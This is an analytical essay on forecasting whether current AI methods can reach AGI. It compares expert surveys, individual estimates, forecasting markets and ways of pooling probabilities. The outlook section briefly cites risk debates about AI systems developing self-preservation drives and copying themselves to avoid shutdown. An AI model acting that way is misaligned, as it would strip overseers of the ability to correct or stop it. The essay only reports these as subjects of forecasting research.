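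The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects probabilities through monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people chosen for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

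In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system, sold commercially, that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

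The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

On the first-system question, an expert who accepts all these medians can give at most a 20% probability to AGI from current methods by 2039, and at most 60% by 2065. The forecasts don't show how the 20% and the 60% divide between current and new methods.

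The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the wave does not include the answers. They would be useful because obstacles other than a missing idea could also prevent a YES. A system could be capable enough but cost more than five times as much as a human worker, or the panel could take several years to agree that a system qualifies.

Few panelists changed their minds much between waves. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, 74% of the participants it could compare were within one point of their earlier forecast on a ten-point scale. The average forecast rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. If opinions about methods change at a similar pace, a figure from last year is still informative, but opinions may have changed a lot since 2019.

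### Probabilities from named people

Two of the clearest individual estimates date from 2019. In an interview with AI Impacts that August, Adam Gleave gave a 10–20% chance that small variants of then-current techniques would produce AGI, and a 40–50% chance that AGI would be something a researcher of the day could readily understand. He gave the remaining 50% or so to something radically different. Subtracting the midpoint of the first range from that of the second leaves about 30% for AGI that needs new algorithms but no deep new theory, which corresponds roughly to the rung of one to three large insights.

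Gleave regarded the small-variants case as almost the same as the claim that AGI just needs more computing power, so his 10–20% covers the two lowest rungs together. He listed several problems that he thought would each take a lot of research, including memory and the huge number of examples networks need. He couldn't imagine one simple trick solving them all, though he found it somewhat plausible that 10,000 times as much computing power would help a lot. He still considered deep learning the most promising known method.

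Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the interview in his *Alignment Newsletter* and disagreed with this part. He gave small variations on current techniques about a 30% chance, assuming vastly more computing power and data, compared with Gleave's 10–20%. In his own interview with AI Impacts about five months earlier, Shah had put the chance of AGI within 20 years at very roughly 50%, and the chance that it would use "essentially current techniques" at 30–40%. He called this phrase "obnoxiously hard to define".

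The 30–40% may assume that AGI arrives within the 20 years, though this is not entirely clear. If it does, Shah's unconditional chance of AGI from current techniques in that period was 0.5 × 30–40%, or 15–20%. The change of wording made little difference to Shah's number, probably because both phrases describe about the same rung. Gleave's two conditions were about one rung apart, and Gleave gave the looser one about three times the probability.

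Neither pair of figures necessarily reflects the person's opinion in 2026. According to Shah's summary, Gleave would raise his estimate if developers reached further milestones by investing more computing power and data, as they did with OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Developers have reached many such milestones since, so by that test his 10–20% should have risen. How far is harder to judge, because "current techniques" meant those of 2019, and anyone updating the estimate has to decide whether today's reasoning models are small variants of the language models that existed then.

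More recent remarks by the heads of AI companies are mostly about when AGI will arrive. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". According to Fortune (2026), he did not expect it to come from models built exactly like today's. He later said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". The 50% is a forecast about timing, so it is not his probability that a breakthrough is necessary.

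If Hassabis's breakthroughs are as large as deep learning itself, his view belongs on the rung of one to three large insights. If they are more like reasoning training, it could belong on the rung below. He also left the lower rungs open. In another 2026 interview, he said that models need to keep learning after training, and that scaling up existing techniques might be enough to achieve this, or it might also take one or two new breakthroughs. His "maybe" therefore looks like real uncertainty, and he has not put a number on it there.

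At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, predicted that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two. Fortune also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the world as already beginning to slip past human-level AGI. Neither statement is about methods, but two years is a short time to discover a new kind of method, scale it up and turn it into a product, so Amodei's forecast makes most sense if he thinks current methods are very likely to be enough. Altman's view is less clear, because he is also betting that there is a better architecture than the transformer. Neither statement includes a probability, so any figure assigned to either man, such as 90%, would be invented.

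Independent forecasters also tend to publish dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts in 2026 by changing two inputs to their model. The first is how quickly AI's time horizon doubles. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. The second input is how long the horizon must be before AI can take over a leading laboratory's coding work. Kokotajlo lowered his median from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

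Both revisions bring the expected date forward, and both extrapolate from systems built with current methods. They therefore suggest more confidence in those methods, at least for coding. But new methods could also sustain the trend, as reasoning training may have done after earlier language models, so a forecaster can trust the trend without having an opinion on which methods will continue it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies three main points on which forecasters disagree: the limits of current approaches, how fast AI's capabilities will grow, and how fast AI will spread through the economy. The review does not endorse any forecast, but it notes that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years.

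### Forecasting sites

The best-known probability from a forecasting site is the 95% on Barnett's Metaculus question about whether the first AGI will be based on deep learning. That figure is from late 2024, when 267 people had made forecasts. It includes every outcome short of replacing deep learning, so a forecaster who expected AGI to require ten ideas as large as the transformer could still answer 95% if they expected the result to be a deep learning system.

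The mean forecast was lower, at 84.8%, which shows that a minority had much stronger doubts. If each forecaster counts equally, the upper half gave between 95% and 100%, so the lower half must have averaged between about 70% and 75%. At most about 30% of forecasters can have given 50% or less, because a larger share would have pulled the mean below 84.8% even if everyone else had given 100%.

The median leaves a 5% probability that AGI will not be based on deep learning, while the mean leaves 15%.

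Manifold's market *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* is much narrower, covering only scale and small variations that leave the system recognisable as an LLM. Its price was much lower, at 48% in December 2024, but had risen to 60% by February 2025.

The rise of 12 points probably means little, because one trader can move the price a long way. A single bet of 500 units of play money moved it from 40% to 65%, and another of 250 moved it from 54% to 63%. The price therefore reflects the view of whoever traded last as much as any considered view of the crowd. Traders also argued over a November 2024 Reuters report that quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of unlabelled text, had levelled off. One trader posted this as evidence against LLMs, and another replied that Sutskever had said pre-training had plateaued,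 not LLMs.

The price may also differ from what the traders believe. Traders have an incentive to bet on the answer that will probably pay out sooner, which favours YES. The market's creator describes another incentive, which favours NO. A trader who thinks that AGI would probably kill everyone has little use for play money in a future where LLMs reach AGI soon, so they gain more from winning in futures where LLMs fall short and people survive for longer. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no obvious way to correct the price for them.

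Taken at face value, the 95% and the 48% are compatible. If LLMs have about an even chance of being capable of AGI, and the first AGI is nearly certain to use deep learning, then much of the remaining probability belongs to other kinds of deep learning systems, which is close to LeCun's position. But the 47-point gap is a poor estimate of the chance that AGI needs a new design within deep learning, because the two sites have different users and their questions differ in more than the choice of method. The 95% is about which method comes first, if AGI arrives at all, while the 48% is about what LLMs could do with a fixed amount of computing power.

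Both readings also come from the early months of reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. Traders and forecasters have since had two more years of evidence, so anyone who wants their current opinion will need to look up the latest values and note the date.

### The answers by rung

The table orders the answers by how large a change of method they allow, with shares of people and probabilities in separate columns. Among the probabilities about methods, the widest category has the highest, as it should. The 80% in the last row can be lower than the 95% because it is the chance that AGI arrives by 2100, whereas the 95% assumes that AGI arrives. The figures in the middle of the table follow the pattern less closely because they come from different people in different years.

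| Source | Date of answers | What the answer is about | Rung | Share of people | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Existing techniques, scaled up, can solve any important NLP problem | Scale alone | 17% agree | – |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | Scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | Scale alone | 76% say "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | Average between 8% and 49%, if "unlikely" means below one third |
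| Gleave, in AI Impacts | August 2019 | AGI from small variants of current techniques | Up to small variations | – | 10–20% |
| Shah | About five months after his 2019 interview | AGI from small variations, with vastly more computing power and data | Up to small variations | – | About 30% |
| Shah | 2019 | AGI using "essentially current techniques" | Up to small variations | – | 30–40% |
| Manifold | December 2024 | An LLM can be an AGI | Up to small variations | – | 48% (60% in February 2025) |
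| Gleave, in AI Impacts | August 2019 | A researcher of 2019 could readily understand the first AGI | Roughly up to one to three large insights | – | 40–50% |
| Hassabis, in Fortune | January 2026 | AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs" | Small variations or one to three large insights | – | None given |
| Barnett | Late 2024 | The first AGI will be based on deep learning | Every rung except the top one | – | Median 95%, mean 84.8% |
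| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Any method | – | Median 80% |

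## Why the answers differ and how to combine them

Averaging the last column of that table makes sense only if the forecasters understood the question in the same way, because otherwise their answers are about different things. When two forecasters share an understanding of the question but disagree about the evidence, a combined figure may well be better than either forecast.

### Wording

The best evidence on wording comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. For the largest, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The questions were about dates, not methods, but the team randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question, so any large gap between the versions must come from the wording.

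Half of the respondents saw three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within each. The other half saw three fixed probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years for each. Both versions are questions about the same curve, which shows the probability rising over time. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years but 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

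*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported this effect in the first survey of the series, which ran in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found it again in a 2019 survey, where fixed probabilities made the expected wait 57% shorter. Nobody knows which version produces more accurate answers, so the 2023 team reached its published date of 2047 by combining the answers of both groups, even though the two should have agreed.

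The gap between 2047 and 2116, the same survey's date for automating every occupation, is harder to interpret because the two groups' questions differed in more than one way. The occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate just before answering may have made full automation seem further away, but researchers would have to change one feature of the questions at a time to find out.

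Grace and colleagues also asked how far respondents' own areas had advanced towards human level during their careers. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median wait of 19 years. Surveying one population of researchers therefore led to estimates of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years, depending on the question.

Very small probabilities can be even more sensitive to wording. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. A forecaster choosing between 1% and 0.01% for "not deep learning" should expect a similar problem.

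None of these experiments varied the wording of a question about methods, but a simple experiment could. Half of a group would estimate the chance that current methods suffice, and the other half the chance that they don't. If the two averages added up to much more or less than 100%, the difference would measure how much the wording matters.

### Who answers

Surveys of researchers about the future of AI had response rates of 21% in 2016, 20% in 2019 and 15% in 2023. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently.

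Researchers can check for nonresponse bias using traits they know for both respondents and non-respondents. A trait causes bias if it differs between the two groups and also predicts the answer. In 2016, respondents had about 2,700 citations on average and non-respondents about 4,500, but citation counts did not predict forecasts, so this difference probably caused little bias. Region did predict forecasts. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. But the share from Asia was similar among respondents (31%) and non-respondents (34%).

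This check can't detect traits that nobody recorded, such as a strong opinion about AI. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues paid respondents and revealed little about the topic in the invitation. Only 7.6% of those who answered said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmed researchers probably did not dominate the sample.

The people who know the newest AI systems best may be the hardest to recruit. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts on LEAP's invitation list but only 8% of its respondents, according to Murphy and colleagues. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents. The team weighted the answers to match the list's makeup, and the main results hardly changed. This correction assumes that the laboratory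 staff who took part think like those who declined, which nobody has been able to check.

A person's profession is a poor guide to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more disagreement within groups than between them.

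Opinions about methods may be an exception. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. They rated the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed with the statement. The average rating was 3.57 among AI safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 in industry.

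Safety researchers and academics differ by about one standard deviation of all the answers, which is large for a survey of this kind. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people at most. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so the 3.57 probably comes from seven people. Most of them had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge.

The mix of professions has only a modest effect on the overall result. Two thirds of the sample were academics, and the average over everyone was 2.54. Giving the three professions equal weight would raise it to 2.75, which is still on the "disagree" side of the midpoint.

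### When they answered and what they had seen

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which survey respondents gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. New information is the obvious explanation, since ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on four additional venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else, so the change in the sample can't explain much of the shift.

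Asking the same people twice is better. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, while a fresh sample of researchers gave about the same date as the whole 2016 group had. With only 49 people, the 14-year shift could be due to chance.

Survey answers can be much older than the publication date, so it helps to check when they were collected. The journal article on the 2023 survey appeared in October 2025, but its respondents had answered before reasoning training came into wide use. A forecaster who treats the survey's 2047 estimate as the opinion of researchers who have worked with reasoning models is dating the answers two years too late, and the estimate has moved by 13 years in a single year.

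The date of a forecast is only a rough guide to what the forecaster knew. Two people may answer on the same day, even though one works with an unreleased model and the other last tried a free chatbot a year ago. Researchers could ask respondents which systems they had used, when, and for what, and then compare the forecasts of people with more and less recent experience.

### What they stand to gain

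People who doubt scaling can have something to gain from their answer, just as the companies that spend heavily on it do. Founders who sell an alternative need investors to doubt scaling. Academics who specialize in symbolic reasoning or robotics compete for grants with colleagues who train neural networks, so they benefit if funders believe that deep learning lacks something their field can supply.

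Having an interest in the answer does not prove bias, because people also choose their work based on what they believe. LeCun was already arguing against scaling while he worked at Meta, which develops LLMs, so his start-up can't be the original source of his doubts. Someone who thinks current methods will reach AGI soon has a reason to join a laboratory that is scaling them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to track whether people's forecasts change after they change jobs.

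The available comparisons don't suggest that working in industry makes people much more confident in current methods. Field's industry group rated these methods slightly lower than academics did, although the group was small and not limited to laboratories whose business depends on scaling. In LEAP, industry staff gave forecasts much like everyone else's. Murphy and colleagues report that laboratory leaders, by contrast, have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel rejects. The leaders may be promoting their companies, or they may know more than the panel does.

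Rewarding accuracy is one way to test whether self-interest affects forecasts. LEAP awards prizes under scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected return when they report what they believe. If laboratory leaders gave later dates under such rules than they give in interviews, self-interest would probably be the reason. The method works best on questions that resolve within a few years, because a prize in 2050 is a weak incentive today.

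### Outlook

Some disagreement remains even when people answer the same question with the same information. Field found that opinions about AI risk fall into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

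A person's opinion about risk may be only weakly related to their opinion on whether AGI needs a new method. The statement about existing paradigms is not among the five beliefs that Field found to be most strongly correlated, although the small sample of safety researchers fits the idea that the second group has more faith in current methods.

Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Respondents' opinions barely changed after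 they read one of four short texts, assigned at random.

A much more thorough attempt to change minds had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. They read the same background material, argued online and in video calls, and learned to summarise the other side's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

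The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on ones that would resolve by 2030, such as whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

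The two sides agreed about how capable AI would become. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory.

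Forecasters may divide in a similar way, with some starting from how often past advances required a new method and others from an argument about what a transformer can learn. A forecaster from each group could discuss the same evidence for weeks and still differ by 40 percentage points.

People who disagree should check whether they differ on something more specific before blaming outlook. Karger and colleagues did this by asking experts how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what would happen to the economy in each case. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI rather than the pace of progress.

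The same technique works for the first-system question. Suppose Ben and Dora both think that the first AGI has an 80% chance of using current methods if it arrives by 2035, and a 40% chance if it arrives later. Assuming that AGI arrives at some point, Ben thinks there is a 75% chance that it arrives by 2035, and Dora thinks there is a 25% chance. Ben's overall probability for current methods is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. Dora's is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%. Their answers about methods differ only because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

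### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

A group's total uncertainty combines how far apart the members' forecasts are with how unsure each member is. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero at 0% and 100%, where the forecaster has no doubt, and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%.

Suppose three people give current methods a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of sufficing. Their average is 50%, so the group's total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The doubt within people is the average of their individual variances, and the disagreement between them is the average squared distance of their forecasts from 50%.

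| Forecast | Doubt within the person | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.143 | 0.107 |

The two averages add up to 0.25, as they must. Disagreement accounts for 43% of the total and individual doubt for 57%. If all three people had said 50%, the total would still be 0.25, but all of it would come from individual doubt. A published average of 50% could therefore come from people who disagree or from people who are all unsure.

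LEAP's roughly even split is only loosely comparable, because it comes from questions about quantities, for which experts gave low, middle and high estimates. The split also depends on how far ahead the experts are forecasting. In their forecasts of the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation for 2025 and 53% for 2030.

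Asking a group's members for their reasons is worthwhile if most of the group's uncertainty comes from disagreement among them, because some may know something the others don't. If most of it comes from members' own doubts, more discussion is unlikely to help and the group needs new evidence.

### Three ways to pool forecasts

Suppose four people answer the same question with 5%, 15%, 30% and 70%. The mean is 30%, and the median, halfway between the middle two answers, is 22.5%.

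Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each forecast to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The four forecasts become odds of about 0.053, 0.176, 0.429 and 2.333. Their product is about 0.0093, and the fourth root of that is about 0.31. Converting back to a probability gives 0.31 ÷ 1.31, or about 24%.

The methods differ most when somebody gives an extreme answer. Here is what happens if the most sceptical person says 0.1% instead of 5%:

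| Method | 5%, 15%, 30%, 70% | 0.1%, 15%, 30%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 29% |
| Median | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 10% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the four has the correct probability but has no idea which. The means also add up to 100% if everyone spreads 100% over the rungs of the ladder, whereas the medians may not. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different rung and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every rung is then 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Murphy and colleagues reported averages for this reason when respondents divided 100% between scenarios, although they used medians elsewhere.

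The median limits the effect of careless or extreme answers. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to the mean used in the Grace surveys, partly because earlier research had found it more accurate and partly because a mean tends to pull forecasts towards the middle. In their data, both methods gave a 50% date of about 2060, but the median produced a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates.

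However, a median can hide the views of a minority. On Barnett's question, the probability that the first AGI will not be based on deep learning is three times as high under the mean forecast as under the median, so someone deciding whether to prepare for that outcome should look at both.

The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. If a result doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after learning the result. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean. Doubling the odds of the 30% mean gives 46%, but doubling each person's odds and then averaging gives 41%. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to extreme answers, as the table shows, and a single forecast of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0%.

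The median is the safest default for a large survey of strangers. The geometric mean suits a few careful forecasters who can explain any answer below 1% or above 99%, and the mean suits questions with several mutually exclusive outcomes. If the three results are far apart, publishing the individual forecasts is more informative than arguing about which average is correct.

All three methods can give a figure too close to 50% when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then learns an independent fact that raises their probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both facts would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%, but all three methods give 80%. Some forecasters correct this by moving the pooled figure away from 50%. The correction is hard to justify for a question about AI methods, because most experts have read the same papers and used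 the same systems.

### When some forecasts should count for more

Equal weighting also works poorly when forecasters' opinions aren't independent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Ten forecasters from one circle may therefore add little to the opinion of one. If three colleagues say 90% and an outsider says 30%, the mean is 75%, but counting the colleagues as one forecaster gives 60%. The 60% figure is better if the colleagues formed their opinion together, and the 75% figure is better if they reached it independently.

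A forecaster's track record justifies extra weight if it covers many settled questions of a similar kind and the forecaster's advantage has lasted over time. Superforecasters stayed unusually accurate over several years of geopolitical tournaments. It is less clear that their record covers similar questions, because predicting the next few years of politics has little in common with predicting which methods will lead to AGI. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare panelists' accuracy on short-term questions with their long-term forecasts, which would show whether the most accurate panelists expect something different from the rest.

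Until then, modest weights are enough, and they usually make little difference. In the example above, counting the 15% forecaster twice lowers the mean from 30% to 27%.

### Keep the rungs apart

Averaging answers to different questions doesn't give a meaningful probability, however they are weighted. Ana's four answers about reaching AGI without a paradigm shift average about 66%, which is not her probability for anything. Averaging Gleave's 10–20% for small variants of current techniques with the 95% on Barnett's question makes the same mistake across two sources.

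In the previous section's table, only the probabilities for "up to small variations" are close to comparable. Shah should count once, because his two figures express about the same opinion. That leaves roughly 15% from Gleave, 30% from Shah and 48% from Manifold in December 2024. The mean is 31%, the median 30% and the geometric mean of odds 29%.

The close agreement between pooling methods is no reason to trust the result. Two of the three forecasts date from around 2019, when "current techniques" meant something else, and the Manifold price is for a question that includes a limit on computing power. Replacing the two older forecasts with new ones could easily change the result more than switching pooling methods would.

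A forecaster can still check answers from different rungs against one another. They should pool the answers for each rung separately, then make sure that the probability that current methods suffice never falls as the definition of "current methods" gets wider. If it does fall, the people or the dates behind the two pools probably differ, and the forecaster should ask one group both questions.

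## Building an estimate from past changes of method and from separate steps

A forecaster can also build an estimate without pooling other people's. One way is to start from how often methods in AI have changed before. Another is to split the question into smaller ones and combine the answers.

### The record of earlier methods

AI researchers have thought before that they had found the right method. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that treated every problem as a search through candidate solutions. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that it failed because the number of candidates grows exponentially for most interesting problems. A round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 possible routes, but one through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion. Other methods had different limits. The perceptron could learn only simple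 distinctions, expert systems left out whatever experts couldn't put into words, and the statistical methods popular around 2000 mostly relied on people to decide which features of the data mattered.

None of these four methods led to AGI, so the current one probably won't either. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of attempts plus two. With no successes in four attempts, the current method has a chance of 1/6, or 17%, which happens to fall within Gleave's 10–20% for small variants of 2019 techniques. But the result depends on how many methods the forecaster divides the history into. Counting two earlier methods would give 25%, and counting eight would give 10%.

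The usual reply is that deep learning doesn't belong in the same group, because none of the others kept improving with more computing power for as long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and that scaling laws have predicted the gains well over limited ranges. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* adds that automated searches for better network designs were a waste of computing power compared with scaling up a standard model.

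How much this reply should change the estimate depends on how often a method that will fall short of AGI still improves with scale for this long. Suppose a method that will reach AGI has a 90% chance of such a run, and one that won't has a 20% chance. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising the estimate from 17% to 47%. If the 20% is instead 50%, the estimate rises only to 26%. We can't tell from history which figure is right, because deep learning is the only method that has had such a run.

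A long run of improvement can also continue through several methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Similarly, recurrent networks improved with more data and computing power before the transformer overtook them. The reply is therefore more convincing for deep learning as a whole than for the transformer.

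### How long the transformer might lead

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated when the next advance as large as the transformer might come. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows if we observe the process at a random moment in its life. If a method has led for *a* years, it will lead for more than *t* further years only if those *a* years are less than a fraction *a*/(*a* + *t*) of its total time in the lead. A random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the end, so the chance that the method leads for more than *t* further years is also *a*/(*a* + *t*). Alexander illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If the sign shows 10 minutes, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or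 86%. If it shows 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for its successor is nine years. The chance that the wait is under three years is 25%, because the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. The chance that it is more than 81 years is 10%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and the 25th percentile is a little over five.

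In early 2025, LeCun hoped for a timeline similar to the faster end of this range. AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports him saying that, if his team's plan worked, they would have systems with "a completely different paradigm" within three to five years. That would be 2028 to 2030, and Alexander's 25th percentile is 2029. But LeCun didn't say how likely the plan was to succeed.

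These figures estimate when a new method will arrive, not whether AGI needs one, so they are more relevant to the first-system question than to the sufficiency question. By the same formula, the transformer has a 69% chance of still being the leading method at the end of 2030, 50% at the end of 2035 and 27% at the end of 2050. If AGI arrives on one of those dates and its developers use the leading method at the time, these are rough probabilities that the first AGI will be a transformer. They are probably too low for the early dates, because AGI by 2030 would suggest that current methods work very well.

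Checking Lindy's law against history is less useful than it seems. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies it to the wooden carts that people once rolled to the beach, making a new prediction each year, and finds that the prediction is usually wrong. But for anything that has ended, the median prediction is too short during the first half of its life and too long during the second, so it looks unbiased on any completed history, whether or not it contains useful information.

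### Rival ways of counting

A constant-rate model assumes that advances arrive at random but at a steady average rate, so the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. If they arrive at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Alexander's list has two large advances since 2010, modern deep learning and the transformer, an average of one every eight years. The model then gives a 46% chance of another within five years, while Lindy's law gives 36%. Adding chatbots and reasoning models makes four advances in 16 years, which raises the chance to 71%. But the 71% includes advances the size of reasoning training, which many people who think AGI needs a new paradigm would not count as one.

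Starting the count in 2010 also inflates the rate, because it guarantees that the period begins with an advance. Excluding that advance lowers the 46% to 27% and the 71% to 61%. Counting all six entries on the list from 1950 gives 33%, but a constant rate fits that longer period badly. The list has no entries between 1967 and 2010, and at a rate of six advances in 76 years, the chance of a given 43-year stretch having none is about 3%.

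The list includes only ancestors of today's LLMs, so it leaves out advances in other parts of AI. Recent steps may also look larger now than they will in 2050. Adding the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation would split the long gap in two. Genewein and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute most of this to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If small changes also account for most of the progress towards AGI, counting breakthroughs is a poor way to predict it.

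Another method starts with how hard the advance looked at the outset. Tom Davidson used it in 2021 to construct priors, or estimates that use very little specific evidence, for AGI timelines. If the chance of success in the first year was *f*, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*). Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule again. For the transformer's successor, a forecaster might set *f* to one in eight. After nine years without a successor, the chance is 6% for the next year and 24% over the next five years.

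Davidson's approach can also measure time in research effort instead of years, which is useful because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. Suppose that the effort per year has doubled every three years since 2017 and keeps doing so. The field will then put in about two and a half times as much effort over the next five years as it has since the transformer appeared. Applying Lindy's law to effort gives a 71% chance of a successor within those five years, with a median wait of under three years. If effort doubles every six years, the chance is 55%.

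| Way of counting | Chance of a new method within five years |
|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from the transformer | 36% |
| Lindy's law, from modern deep learning | 24% |
| Constant rate, two advances since 2010 | 46% |
| Constant rate, four advances since 2010 | 71% |
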